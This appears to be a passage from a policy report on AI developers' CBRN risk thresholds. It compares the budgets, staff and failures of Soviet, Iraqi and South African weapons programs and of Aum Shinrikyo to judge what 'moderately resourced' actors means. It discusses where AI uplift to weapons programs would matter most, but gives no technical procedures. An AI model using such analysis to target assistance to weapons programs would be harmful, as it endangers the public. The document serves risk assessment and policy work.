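A user needs skill to benefit from a model that makes mistakes, which is an important weakness in the argument that experts need a stronger model. Suppose a model writes a ten-step procedure for purifying an ordinary food enzyme and gets one step wrong. A student follows it, loses two weeks and cannot tell which step failed. A biochemist notices the wrong salt concentration before starting, corrects it and uses the other nine steps, and so gets more out of the answer despite knowing more to begin with. People with a laboratory can also test suggestions that others would have to take on trust.

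MITRE's 2024 assessment gives this objection some support. It concluded that AI shortens timelines and lowers barriers, but that it was highly unlikely to give an unskilled actor dramatic capabilities. If that pattern persists, a company that tests only for novice uplift will detect the danger late, after more skilled people have been benefiting for some time.

However, the skilled people who gain first need not belong to a state program. Colleagues in an established program can catch errors, but they could also have supplied the right procedure themselves. The largest gains may go to people between novices and state programs, such as a trained biologist who has access to a laboratory but lacks one particular specialty. They are skilled enough to use the model and still have gaps it can fill. The objection therefore supports a middle tier more strongly than it supports moving states to the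 bottom. Anthropic's working definition of CBRN-4 came close to describing such a group with its entry-level PhD biologists, but only as people who might rise to the level of a world-class state team.

The lower tier's safeguards also protect against more people than its threshold describes. Once a developer turns on classifiers, they block a biologist's questions as well as a student's. Anthropic can exempt vetted organizations, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), but other users face the same restrictions whatever their training. Skilled individuals are therefore a particular concern before a model reaches the lower threshold. After that, the remaining gap is theft of the model, which requires skill at hacking more than at biology.

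The advantage of skilled users may also shrink as models do more of the work themselves. In a previous RAND study, people generally struggled with hacking tasks even with AI assistance, which gave no statistically significant uplift. Sperisen and colleagues found that people with no special expertise could complete such tasks with the AI agents of 2026. An agent that can run its own attack, detect that it failed and try again does not need a user who can spot the error. Hacking suits agents unusually well, though, because every step takes place on a computer. People still have to carry out laboratory work, so those with hands-on experience will keep an advantage there for longer.

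The case for placing states higher depends on whether a model's knowledge or its reliability limits what people can do with it. Experts already have most of the knowledge needed for known weapons, so a reliable model would help novices more. Nobody has the knowledge needed for a novel weapon, and a model's proposed design is a guess until someone builds and tests it. A program with laboratories and a test site can do that, but a novice has no way to tell a good design from a useless one.

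## What state weapons programs cost: the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa

Three state programs give some idea of the money, staff and facilities that "moderately resourced" might mean. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons program in history, the obvious model for the "world-class" team in Anthropic's working definition of CBRN-4. Iraq and South Africa each worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons with far fewer resources, and their programs show how much the cost depends on the type of weapon.

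None of these governments meant to publish its records, so the evidence is uneven. Soviet scientists defected or talked after the country broke up, UN inspectors searched Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and a truth commission and a criminal trial exposed the South African program. Auditors traced South Africa's spending company by company, but the Soviet program's own documents remain classified, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016). Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet program comes from people in its nominally civilian half, who were not cleared to know about decisions at the top.

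### The Soviet biological program

In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) dates the start of the program to 1928 and its great expansion to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the expansion. A few months later, the Soviet Union signed the treaty that banned biological weapons. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the program had continued until March of that year. The United States and Britain said the program was still running in September, and Leitenberg says it is not known when, or whether, it closed for good.

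The expanded program consisted mainly of facilities run by the ministries of defense, agriculture and health and by Biopreparat, an organization that hid weapons work behind civilian biotechnology and drug companies. Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight were reserve plants, which together could have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* also reports about 50 centers, some of which did only part of their work for the program. Other sites on such lists were workshops, garages or cover operations, so a count of sites overstates the number of weapons laboratories.

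Estimates of the Soviet program's staff differ by a factor of two or more. *Biological Weapons*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives 25,000 to 32,000 people at the peak, in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes. Other estimates exceed 60,000 for the late 1980s. Some of the gap probably comes from whom each estimate includes. The Ministry of Defense had perhaps 15,000 workers of its own, and according to FAS about half the staff worked on cures and antidotes, whom some analysts might leave out. Single institutes were also very large. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the virology center Vector lost an estimated 3,500 employees between the late 1980s and 1994.

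The cost is the least reliable of the Soviet figures. Biopreparat probably cost at least 1.5 billion rubles in its first 15 years, or 100 million rubles a year. If it employed 25,000 people, that is 4,000 rubles per person per year, about twice the average Soviet wage of the period, which leaves little for buildings and equipment. Either the true total was well above this minimum or other budgets paid for part of the program. The Ministry of Defense facilities, at least, had separate funding. At the official exchange rate, 1.5 billion rubles was about $2 billion, but the Soviet state set that rate, and it is a poor guide to what a ruble could buy.

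FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the program by far the largest and most sophisticated that any nation has undertaken. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents, along with systems to deliver them. It had expanded the program to make better weapons with the new techniques of molecular genetics, but almost two decades later the stockpile still consisted of genetically unmodified strains. The delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. FAS lists long-range missiles among the means of delivery, but Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile.

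This matters for a threshold that lists "novel weapons design" as an example of dangerous help. If a model enabled a smaller state to field a genetically engineered weapon, that state's arsenal would be more advanced in this respect than the Soviet stockpile ever was. The other main Soviet achievement, making known agents in enormous quantities, depended on factories, which a model cannot supply.

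### What a program should cost, according to a 1993 estimate

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) gives rough cost estimates for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Office, which advised the US Congress, estimated that the cheapest nuclear program, making one bomb a year openly and without international controls, would cost about $200 million. A larger, secret program could cost $2 billion to $10 billion and might still fail or be discovered. A chemical arsenal of several hundred tons would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. Enough biological agent for a large arsenal might cost less than $10 million.

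US consumer prices are now about 2.3 times what they were then, so the minimum for a nuclear program would be about $460 million today and the ceiling for a biological one about $23 million. Nuclear programs are expensive mainly because of the plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which the Office called the greatest single obstacle for most countries. Chemical and biological programs can use equipment and staff from ordinary industry.

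Partial success is worth less in a nuclear program than in a chemical or biological one. A nuclear weapon produces no yield without a minimum amount of material, so a state that makes a tenth of the uranium it needs for one bomb has nothing it can use. The effect of a chemical or biological weapon is roughly proportional to the quantity, so a state still has a chemical weapon if it makes only a tenth of the nerve agent it planned. Help that shortens a nuclear program by a year or two may therefore have no visible result until the program is nearly finished.

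The Office's biological estimate covers the production of known agents by a state that can hire industrial microbiologists, who the Office thought were widely available. It does not include years of research or failed experiments, and the Office treated turning an agent into a dependable weapon as a separate and harder problem. The Soviet Union spent 1.5 billion rubles on Biopreparat, which is about 200 times the Office's ceiling at the official exchange rate. Waste and scale explain part of the difference, but much of the extra money paid for research that the estimate leaves out.

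### Iraq

The Office estimated that Iraq had spent 10 to 20 times the cost of a minimal nuclear program, or "many billions of dollars". Ten to twenty times $200 million is only $2 billion to $4 billion, so the Office may have started from a higher figure. Iraq spent the money on several methods of enriching uranium at once, on complex and sometimes duplicate facilities, and on keeping them secret. Western intelligence agencies missed one of the enrichment projects before the war, and Iraq later buried equipment from it in the desert to hide it from inspectors.

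Despite this spending, Iraq had not built a bomb when the war ended its program. The Office thought few countries of concern could match the resources Iraq had devoted to its program, though Iran probably could. Iraq was unusually rich for a country seeking its first nuclear weapon, but its program was small next to those of the established nuclear powers.

There is no comparable total for the chemical and biological programs, but the Office's general prices are a rough guide. At those prices, a chemical arsenal would have cost Iraq between a twentieth and a two-hundredth of what it spent on the nuclear program. Even so, the Office noted that Iraq had difficulty making one nerve agent and that its supply of another was of poor quality.

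The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, dated the biological program's early ambitions to 1960–1985 and its "near-realization" to 1985–1991 in its final report of 2004. Other accounts date the start of the program to 1974 and agree that Iraq was producing and stockpiling large quantities between 1988 and 1991. The program therefore took either three years or more than a decade to reach that point, depending on whether one counts from 1985 or 1974. This makes it hard to measure whether a model has accelerated a program, because much of a program's history may consist of false starts.

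Iraq's intelligence service founded the biological program, and the Iraq Survey Group found that the service kept direct or indirect connections with the program afterwards. The Group also concluded that Iraq's capability in all these weapons was essentially destroyed in 1991, although Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended. Iraq after 1991 shows that a state's resources can change. It still had people who had worked on weapons but had lost most of the facilities, so describing it by its expertise would give a different impression than describing it by its sites.

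### South Africa

South Africa started its chemical and biological program, code-named Project Coast, in 1981 and officially closed it in 1995. Wouter Basson, a young military doctor, ran it day to day. Gould (2005), in *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981*, reports a forensic auditor's finding that the military allocated R418.2 million to the project between April 1983 and February 1992. That was about $170 million to $210 million at the exchange rate for most of the later 1980s, roughly 2 to 2.5 rand to the dollar.

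More than half the money went to two front companies that the military had set up. Delta G Scientific did the chemical work and cost R127.4 million. Roodeplaat Research Laboratories did the biological work and cost R98.4 million. Another R66 million paid for protective suits for soldiers, so a large part of the program's spending was defensive.

*Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002) divides Delta G's total into about R40 million for land, buildings and equipment, R50 million for operations, and R37 million that the state spent on selling the company to private owners around 1990. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Chemical Overview* gives a lower figure for building and equipping the campus, about R30 million.

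Delta G had 165 employees in 1987, about 20 of them scientists. Its site north of Johannesburg had four laboratories and three production plants. Roodeplaat was smaller, with 31 technical professionals (11 graduates and 20 technicians) in six departments, each with one expert. Its laboratories stood on 350 hectares outside Pretoria and were fully working by 1985, about three years after the company was founded.

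Project Coast split its spending fairly evenly between chemical and biological work. Delta G cost about 1.3 times as much as Roodeplaat, and the 1991–92 budget set aside R14 million for chemical research and R10.5 million for biological research, which is the same ratio. The Office of Technology Assessment's prices suggest a much wider gap, but they were for arsenals, and Project Coast was mainly a research program. A laboratory with a few dozen staff costs about the same whether it employs chemists or biologists.

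Project Coast also cost more than the Office's ceiling without producing an arsenal. Roodeplaat cost about $40 million to $50 million (not adjusted for inflation), at least four times that ceiling, and Gould and Folb found no evidence that it made or stockpiled large quantities of anything. This was partly because the project, they concluded, mostly sought poisons for assassinations and chemicals for controlling crowds. Delta G did produce chemicals on a large scale, making about 20 tons of tear gas and about a ton each of two street drugs, for purposes that remain unclear.

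The project had R341 million available between March 1987 and February 1993. The auditor believed that about R37 million of this had been misappropriated. The court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002.

South Africa's nuclear program was separate from Project Coast, whose accounts do not include it. The program began in 1974, according to Gould and Folb. South Africa built nuclear weapons while under international sanctions and later destroyed them, whereas Iraq spent billions without building any.

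The table compares the costs. The present-day figures are adjusted for US consumer prices and are approximate, especially those converted from rubles or rand.

| Program or estimate | Cost at the time | In today's dollars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological program | At least 1.5 billion rubles (about $2 billion at the official rate) | About $8 billion | Biopreparat's first 15 years, without the Ministry of Defense sites |
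| Iraqi nuclear program | $2 billion to $4 billion, perhaps more | $5 billion to $9 billion, perhaps more | The whole program before 1991 |
| South African chemical company | R127.4 million ($50 million to $65 million) | $140 million to $180 million | Delta G, including its privatization |
| South African biological company | R98.4 million ($40 million to $50 million) | $110 million to $140 million | Roodeplaat, including its privatization |
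| Project Coast as a whole | R418.2 million ($170 million to $210 million) | $450 million to $600 million | April 1983 to February 1992, including protective equipment |
| 1993 estimate, nuclear | $200 million | $460 million | One bomb a year, made openly |
| 1993 estimate, nuclear, secret | $2 billion to $10 billion | $5 billion to $23 billion | A larger program, with no assurance of success |
| 1993 estimate, chemical | Tens of millions of dollars | Roughly $50 million to $200 million | Hundreds of tons of agent |
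| 1993 estimate, biological | Under $10 million | Under $23 million | Enough agent for a large arsenal, without the research |

### What held the programs back

These programs did not get results in proportion to what they spent. The political scientist Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* that success depends on intangible factors, such as how a program organizes and manages its work, as well as on information and expertise. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, concludes that bioweapons development is slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely meets expectations however much a state invests.

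Her argument centers on tacit knowledge, including skills that a team holds together and no single member could write down. A program that breaks up a team therefore loses ability that it cannot easily replace by buying documents or hiring one expert.

Purges and relocations disrupted the Soviet program's early teams. Its founder, Yakov Fishman, fell victim to Stalin's purges in 1937, and the secret police arrested many microbiologists and made some of them work in prison laboratories. The main military institute also moved three times in about five years. The first move came after a deputy director accidentally infected himself, traveled to Moscow and died there, along with two people he had infected. The German invasion forced the other two moves. Zilinskas nevertheless thinks enough scientists survived to keep the program going.

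After 1972 the greater problem was that the work was divided among organizations that kept secrets from one another. *Barriers to Bioweapons* presents the Soviet program as a case of failed integration. Zilinskas writes, for example, that Biopreparat's scientists learned about parts of the plan from military colleagues during joint work or in relaxed conversation. Political leaders had little control either. Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev and the Politburo, and that Boris Yeltsin seems to have thought he could end the program by decree.

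Some of the money also went to catching up in ordinary science. Soviet biology was well behind the West's around 1970, and Zilinskas argues that scientists used the military's interest to bring genetic engineering into the country. A state with a strong biotechnology industry would not have this expense.

Project Coast was small enough that secrecy affected individual workers. At Delta G, staff replaced the labels on incoming raw materials with code names. The production manager received instructions and ingredients but not the name of what he was making, although he could often guess. The scientists had no open forum to discuss technical problems. Scaling up from laboratory quantities also went badly. The man in charge of the first attempt to produce tear gas had no formal qualifications in chemistry, and a colleague called the work "a horror show". After a spill, the work moved to another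 laboratory, where there was a second accident and then a fire.

The front companies also had advantages. They let scientists talk to colleagues abroad, paid better salaries than the military could, and made it easier to buy equipment under sanctions. A program can hide its work from outsiders and still let its own staff discuss it openly, but South Africa chose to restrict discussion inside the program too.

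Secrecy weakened financial control over procurement. The judge at Basson's trial summarized the supervising committee's attitude as "We give the money. You bring the product." The committee usually met once a year and mostly discussed the budget. When the military's finance chief asked for copies of the project's contracts in 1992, he heard that they were in a safe somewhere or that the only person with access was abroad. *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (Gould and Folb, 2000) reports testimony that only Basson knew the details, but cautions that his superiors may have said this to protect themselves.

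Reviewers have largely accepted the evidence in *Barriers to Bioweapons*. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, participants agreed that the empirical work was outstanding and praised the interviews in particular. The conclusion is harder to apply, partly because it refers to "expected results," which depend on what each government expected. The Soviet program fell short of its government's hopes for engineered weapons but was still extremely dangerous, because it could produce thousands of tons of ordinary ones.

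Written information helped the Soviet program. Leitenberg notes that it benefited from two books by a leading figure in the American wartime program, and that the Soviet military apparently copied technical details from reports that the US Department of Defense had made public. Almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American program. The documents showed a large, well-staffed organization which directions were worth pursuing, but they did not give the Soviet Union a working program on their own. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly thought that a few veterans of the Soviet nuclear program could greatly speed up another country's work, mainly by steering it away from designs that would not work.

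A strong AI model might offer a state program that kind of steering, which would help most where expertise was thin. Roodeplaat had one expert per department, so no colleague could check that person's judgment on a specialized question. A model that could give a competent second opinion would have added more there than at Vector, which had thousands of staff. It might also partly get around secrecy, because teams that could not talk to each other could each consult the same model on a closed network. It would do nothing about purges, embezzlement or officers who lied to their superiors.

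How much a model helps a program therefore depends on what is holding the program back, and the budget is a poor guide to that. More money would not have fixed the Soviet program's divided organization. Iraq spent heavily on parallel methods partly because it did not know which would work, and better technical advice might have saved it some of that money. An evaluator who knows only that a program is "moderately resourced" cannot tell whether it lacks advice, equipment or competent management.

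### The range that "moderately resourced" could cover

For biological weapons, Roodeplaat is a reasonable low end for "moderately resourced." It had 31 technical staff at one site, less than a third of the 100 people RAND assigns to a standard operation by a leading state's hackers. It cost roughly $12 million to $16 million a year in today's money, including its privatization. The high end must be below the Soviet program, which had 25,000 people or more and at least 40 sites. Within those limits, "moderately resourced" could describe programs that differ in size by a factor of several hundred.

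| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 31 technical staff, one site, about $12 million to $16 million a year | Several thousand staff and many sites, below the Soviet scale |
| Chemical | 165 staff, about 20 of them scientists, one campus, about $15 million to $20 million a year | Industrial plants making hundreds of tons, $50 million to $200 million in total |
| Nuclear | One bomb a year without secrecy, about $460 million | Several enrichment methods at hidden sites, $5 billion to $9 billion or more |

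The nuclear row needs the most care because Iraq spent more than most states could have. Its spending fits better as the upper limit of "moderate" than as a typical case. Iraq's nuclear budget would have paid for one of the best-funded biological programs in history, while Roodeplaat's budget would not have covered even the lowest estimate for a nuclear weapons program.

Facilities vary as much as budgets and are harder to judge from outside. Delta G did some commercial work to pass as an ordinary chemical company, and several Soviet sites passed as drug or biotechnology companies. A state with a modern pharmaceutical industry may already have most of the equipment it needs for chemical and biological weapons, so it could have large resources even with a tiny weapons budget. Fewer civilian facilities can make nuclear material, and the sites that do are easier to recognize, though Iraq hid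 some.

Staff is the resource that matters most for measuring what a model adds, and Project Coast suggests that a state program can have very few specialists. Its two main companies together had about 50 scientists and technicians, and far fewer recognized experts. A program of that size would fit the CBRN-4 wording, and its staff could plausibly include the entry-level PhD biologists of the working definition.

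A wealthy private group could also afford the smallest programs in the range. The budget in Anthropic's 2026 example, a team with millions of dollars, is well below the total cost of any of these programs but not far below what Roodeplaat spent in a year.

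## Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy group without a state

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect that made its own sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attacks killed about 20 people and injured thousands. The sect had some trained scientists and enough money for a weapons program like South Africa's, but no government behind it. It therefore falls between Anthropic's two tiers of 2025, one for people with basic technical backgrounds and the other for state programs.

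Much of what outsiders know about the weapons work comes from the sect's former leaders. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Before the project, Japanese authorities had shown little interest in the sect's biological program, which appears to have harmed nobody.

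### Money, people and buildings

The sect began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, at first preached that his followers could avert an apocalypse. After the sect spent millions of dollars on a 1990 parliamentary election and won very few votes, Asahara set out to start the apocalypse himself. The weapons work continued, with interruptions, until police raided the sect in March 1995.

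Five years is a long time for a terrorist project. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project on how AI developers should describe attackers, cites a US dataset in which 98% of terrorist plots took less than three years.

Japanese officials valued the sect's assets at more than 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Members handed over their savings and homes, and the sect ran computer shops and noodle restaurants. It spent only a small part of this wealth on weapons. Zhang estimates that the sarin program cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars, which is roughly half of what South Africa spent on its chemical front company and, after adjusting for inflation, about 3% of the sect's assets.

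"Moderately resourced" could refer to a group with $1 billion, which is rich by any standard, or to a $69 million program, which is small for a state. Both sums are far above the cost of ordinary terrorism. Zhang notes that nearly all of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, and puts the September 11 attacks at about $900,000 in today's money.

The size of the weapons staff is harder to determine. The sect was organized like a government, and its science ministry reportedly had more than 300 members, including skilled scientists. But Bleek found that about a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, while lower-ranking members staffed the weapons facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for. A developer could reasonably picture this group as a program of 300 people or a team of twelve.

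Few of the people in charge had trained for the work they did. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the sarin team, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the sect had better laboratories than his university. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological program, had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but the sect was trying to grow bacteria. Hideo Murai, the science minister, was a physicist.

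The sect also had places to work. The Senate staff listed 16 properties in Japan, and Bleek counts about two dozen. At its complex near Mount Fuji, the sect's engineers built a plant intended to produce tons of sarin a year.

### Why the chemical program did better

The biological program failed. The sect made ten attempts to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo, according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a review of an earlier case. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. Bleek thinks the sect most likely never had a harmful strain of either bacterium, and would probably have failed at several later steps even with one.

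The chemical program partly succeeded. It produced enough sarin for two lethal attacks, but an accident had shut the large plant months before the subway attack, and the sect used a hastily made batch. According to the CNAS study's summary, which Wittes (2011) reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, the chemical program was more capable than the subway attack suggested.

Danzig's explanation relies on tacit knowledge. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can "follow the recipe". Scholars disagree about how sharp this contrast is. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of debates about synthetic biology, cites researchers who think all laboratory science depends on tacit knowledge. One of them, Harry Collins, has argued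 that even using a bread machine requires it.

The sect's record cannot settle that dispute, because the two programs also differed in leadership, with a chemist running the chemical work and a virologist running the bacterial work. If the sect had recruited an experienced bacteriologist and put a physicist in charge of the sarin, the results might have been closer.

Other cases suggest that both explanations are partly right. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, reports that al Qaeda gave its biological work to a man whose laboratory experience was routine medical testing, and that he achieved nothing. The Islamic State made poor-quality mustard agent in 2015, apparently through the work of one French national. The lethal anthrax letters of 2001 came from a highly trained researcher at a leading US biodefense laboratory. This suggests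 that one person with the right training could succeed even in biology, but that researcher already had access to the bacteria. *Chemical Terrorism* (National Academies, 2024) finds that chemical agents have still caused more harm in terrorists' hands than biological or radiological ones.

Poor management caused many of the program's other failures. The sect's hierarchy could start and fund a program quickly, but it gave power to people who were poorly placed to judge the work. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Endo told colleagues that he had mastered a difficult technique in two weeks, although a postdoctoral researcher in a Japanese laboratory had tried it for six months and failed. The sect also ignored its own evidence. Its botulinum product had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned did not become ill, but the sect still sprayed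 the liquid from trucks.

Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame the problems in the sect's nuclear and chemical efforts on fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological limits and a capricious leadership. The sect sent members to Serbia to look for designs of earthquake machines and bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium.

To reduce the risk of leaks, Aum's leadership group did most of the important tasks itself, which limited the skills available. Leitenberg mentions two senior members of the sect, a physician and a metallurgist with a PhD, who had no part in the biological program, though he doubts they could have helped much.

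Fear of the police was just as disruptive. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect assumed a raid on its weapons sites would follow and dismantled them. The police did not know the sites existed. Even after they had evidence of chemical weapons, they could not prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

South African officials did not have to worry about a police raid on Project Coast. The Islamic State had some of the same protection without being a recognized state. Leitenberg thinks the group's control of the large city of Mosul very likely helped it make mustard agent because the work could go on undisturbed. Such protection is probably the most important thing a state adds for a group that already has money.

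An AI model could not have provided that protection, but it might have eased the shortage of people. A secretive group could consult a model running on its own computers without recruiting anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that groups like Aum could do far more damage with such help. That is plausible for a group that lacks one specialist, but less so for a leadership that ignored its own test results, because it would also have had to listen to the model's warnings.

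### Which description fits the sect

According to Zhang's summary, *Barriers to Bioweapons* divides people into novices, experts and "sub-experts", who have advanced training in a relevant discipline but no practical experience of weapons work. Tsuchiya fit that last description well when the sect began its work. Anthropic's lower 2025 tier describes people with less training than he had, and its upper tier describes people working for a government.

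Neither tier would have covered a model that could help only people like him. For example, a model might find the mistake in a trained chemist's plan but be unable to guide a science graduate through the whole project. It would have fallen below CBRN-3 because it did not significantly help people with basic backgrounds. Read literally, CBRN-4 would also have excluded it unless it substantially helped a state. Anthropic's testers might still have worried about such a model, but the policy would not have required them to act.

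Anthropic's early 2026 wording, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", does not mention states. The sect's chemical program easily fits that description. Its biological program had the money, but its expert was a virologist, who arguably does not count as an expert in bacteriology.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also describes its "moderately capable groups" without reference to a state. They have hundreds of researchers, PhD-level but not world-class skills in biology, and sophisticated facilities. Such a group is closer to a large company than to Aum, whose science ministry had more than 300 members but whose leaders did most of the key weapons work themselves.

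| Description of the actor | The sect's chemical program | The sect's biological program |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 (2025): people with basic technical backgrounds | Better trained than described | Better trained than described, though in the wrong field |
| CBRN-4 (2025), main clause: moderately resourced state programs | No | No |
| CBRN-4 (2025), working definition: team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists | No, because it concerns biology | Doubtful |
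| Anthropic (early 2026): moderately resourced expert-backed teams | Yes | Doubtful |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*: hundreds of researchers with PhD-level skills | No | No |

The table gives a reason not to name a state in the threshold. Doing so would exclude Aum's chemical program, which killed people, and would not help in judging its biological program, because that judgment depends on Endo's skills.

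Naming a state also makes it easier to conclude that a model is below the threshold, because an evaluator who imagines a government program will probably assume it has several specialists who check one another's work. Endo does not seem to have had such colleagues.

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes rather than by identity or affiliation: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. The sect would be in the top category for money (more than $10 million), time (more than six months) and probably organization (100 members or more), but lower for knowledge. These ratings distinguish what the sect had from what it lacked, which the label "moderately resourced" does not. But Zhang describes the top money category as "nation-state and near-state-level" and warns that there is little data behind it.

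State backing still matters for one purpose, judging who could steal a model. Anthropic's ASL-3 security was meant to resist terrorist groups but not every insider, and the sect relied on insiders. It recruited soldiers and police officers, and some of the soldiers warned it of a police raid. It also had members in major electronics and chemical companies. Its followers broke into a Mitsubishi factory and an electronics laboratory to look for weapons technology. A similar group today might try to recruit an employee of an AI company.

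### Whether such groups are too rare to matter

In 2018, Leitenberg called the threat of terrorism with any of these weapons "very low". About 22 years passed between the sect's first sarin and the next time a non-state group synthesized a chemical warfare agent, the Islamic State's mustard. Leitenberg thought well-organized groups such as Hezbollah would presumably not pursue such weapons, and could not name a group to worry about apart from al Qaeda and the Islamic State, both much weakened. Ten years before Leitenberg's assessment, two US officials had privately said that several terrorist groups were interested in biological weapons, but no such group had appeared since.

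Biological terrorism has been rare. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that 0.02% of all terrorist attacks have been biological. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* found few attempts to attack people with highly dangerous pathogens in those four decades, and Aum Shinrikyo was the only group to make one. Although Aum is an unusual case, it has been very influential, and Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, describes the sect as the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policymakers.

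Supporters of a broader threshold reply that AI could make attacks more frequent. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating AI risks, sets out Holden Karnofsky's argument that the people who could make a biological weapon and the people who want to make one overlap very little. If a model gave the necessary skills to those who want to make one, the past frequency of attacks would be a poor guide to future risk. This argument is strongest for novices and applies only partly to a group like Aum, which already had the intention and some of the skill.

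The sect's own record gives better reasons for caution. Nobody outside the sect noticed its biological attacks in 1990, and the police did not test samples from its 1993 anthrax release until after the subway attack. Counts of past attempts may therefore miss other groups that failed unnoticed and stopped. A group's intentions can also change quickly. The sect went from yoga classes to spraying what it believed was a deadly toxin in about five years, and few analysts in 1988 would have listed it as dangerous.

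David Ignatius, a columnist whom CNAS (2011) quoted when it released the study, compared the situation to Russian roulette, because most extremist groups turn out to be harmless but a few do not. Those few can matter even if they are rare. Suppose a group like Aum appears once in 25 years, and a model raises its chance of carrying out an attack that kills 100,000 people by ten percentage points. That adds 400 expected deaths a year, more than the 90 from novices in the earlier invented example. If the attack killed only 1,000 people, it would add four. How much such groups matter depends mainly on whether they could cause an epidemic, which Aum never came close to doing.

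The rarity of groups like Aum is therefore a reasonable argument against a separate tier for wealthy sects, with its own tests and safeguards. It matters less if the upper tier is worded to include them, because a developer that already has to test whether its model helps trained experts could cover a group like Aum in the same tests.

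## State programs suspected today and the AI misuse seen so far

Few groups have imitated Aum Shinrikyo, but the US government believes that Russia and North Korea run offensive biological weapons programs today, and it suspects other states of chemical or biological work that treaties forbid. Two public documents contain most of its views. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported in April on other countries' compliance with arms control agreements during 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or ODNI (2026), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published its Annual Threat Assessment in March.

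### What the United States believes

The State Department defines a biological warfare program as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire, develop, modify, produce or keep biological agents for possible use as weapons. The definition has no minimum budget, staff or number of sites, so a finding that a program exists is weak evidence of whether it is "moderately resourced".

| | U.S. State Department, on biological weapons | ODNI, on chemical and biological weapons | The state's own declarations under the biological treaty |
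|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive program, inherited from the Soviet Union | Is developing new capabilities; probably can make and use traditional biological agents | "Nothing new to declare" |
| North Korea | Has a national-level offensive program | Maintains chemical weapons capabilities; probably can make and use traditional biological agents | One report, in 1990, that there was nothing relevant to report |
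| China | Had a program from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s; too little information to tell whether China eliminated it | Probably has capabilities that threaten US and allied forces and civilians | Yearly reports since 1989, none of which mentions an offensive program |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | The same intention, and a breach of the chemical treaty, before the US-led attack of February 2026 | No biodefense program, only "some defensive studies" |

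The State Department wrote without qualification that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs, while ODNI wrote that "adversary states" probably maintain them. US intelligence agencies use "probably" for a likelihood of roughly 55% to 80%.

The State Department covers chemical weapons in a separate report. ODNI's claims about Russia's use of them are more definite than anything it wrote about biology. It says Russian intelligence services have used a nerve agent in two assassination attempts since 2018, and Russian troops have used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022. The United States (2025) told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical treaty, that Russia's chemicals included chloropicrin, a choking agent. It also repeated its finding that Sudan had used chemical weapons, a finding Sudan had set up a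 committee to investigate. An earlier State Department list of countries that had broken the treaty consisted of Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria, according to *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022).

According to ODNI, most states with chemical or biological programs have developed weapons for tactical purposes such as targeted killings and special operations, and some have also pursued large-scale capabilities for the battlefield. The tactical programs resemble South Africa's Project Coast, so the low end of "moderately resourced" probably describes programs that exist now.

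### Denials and doubts

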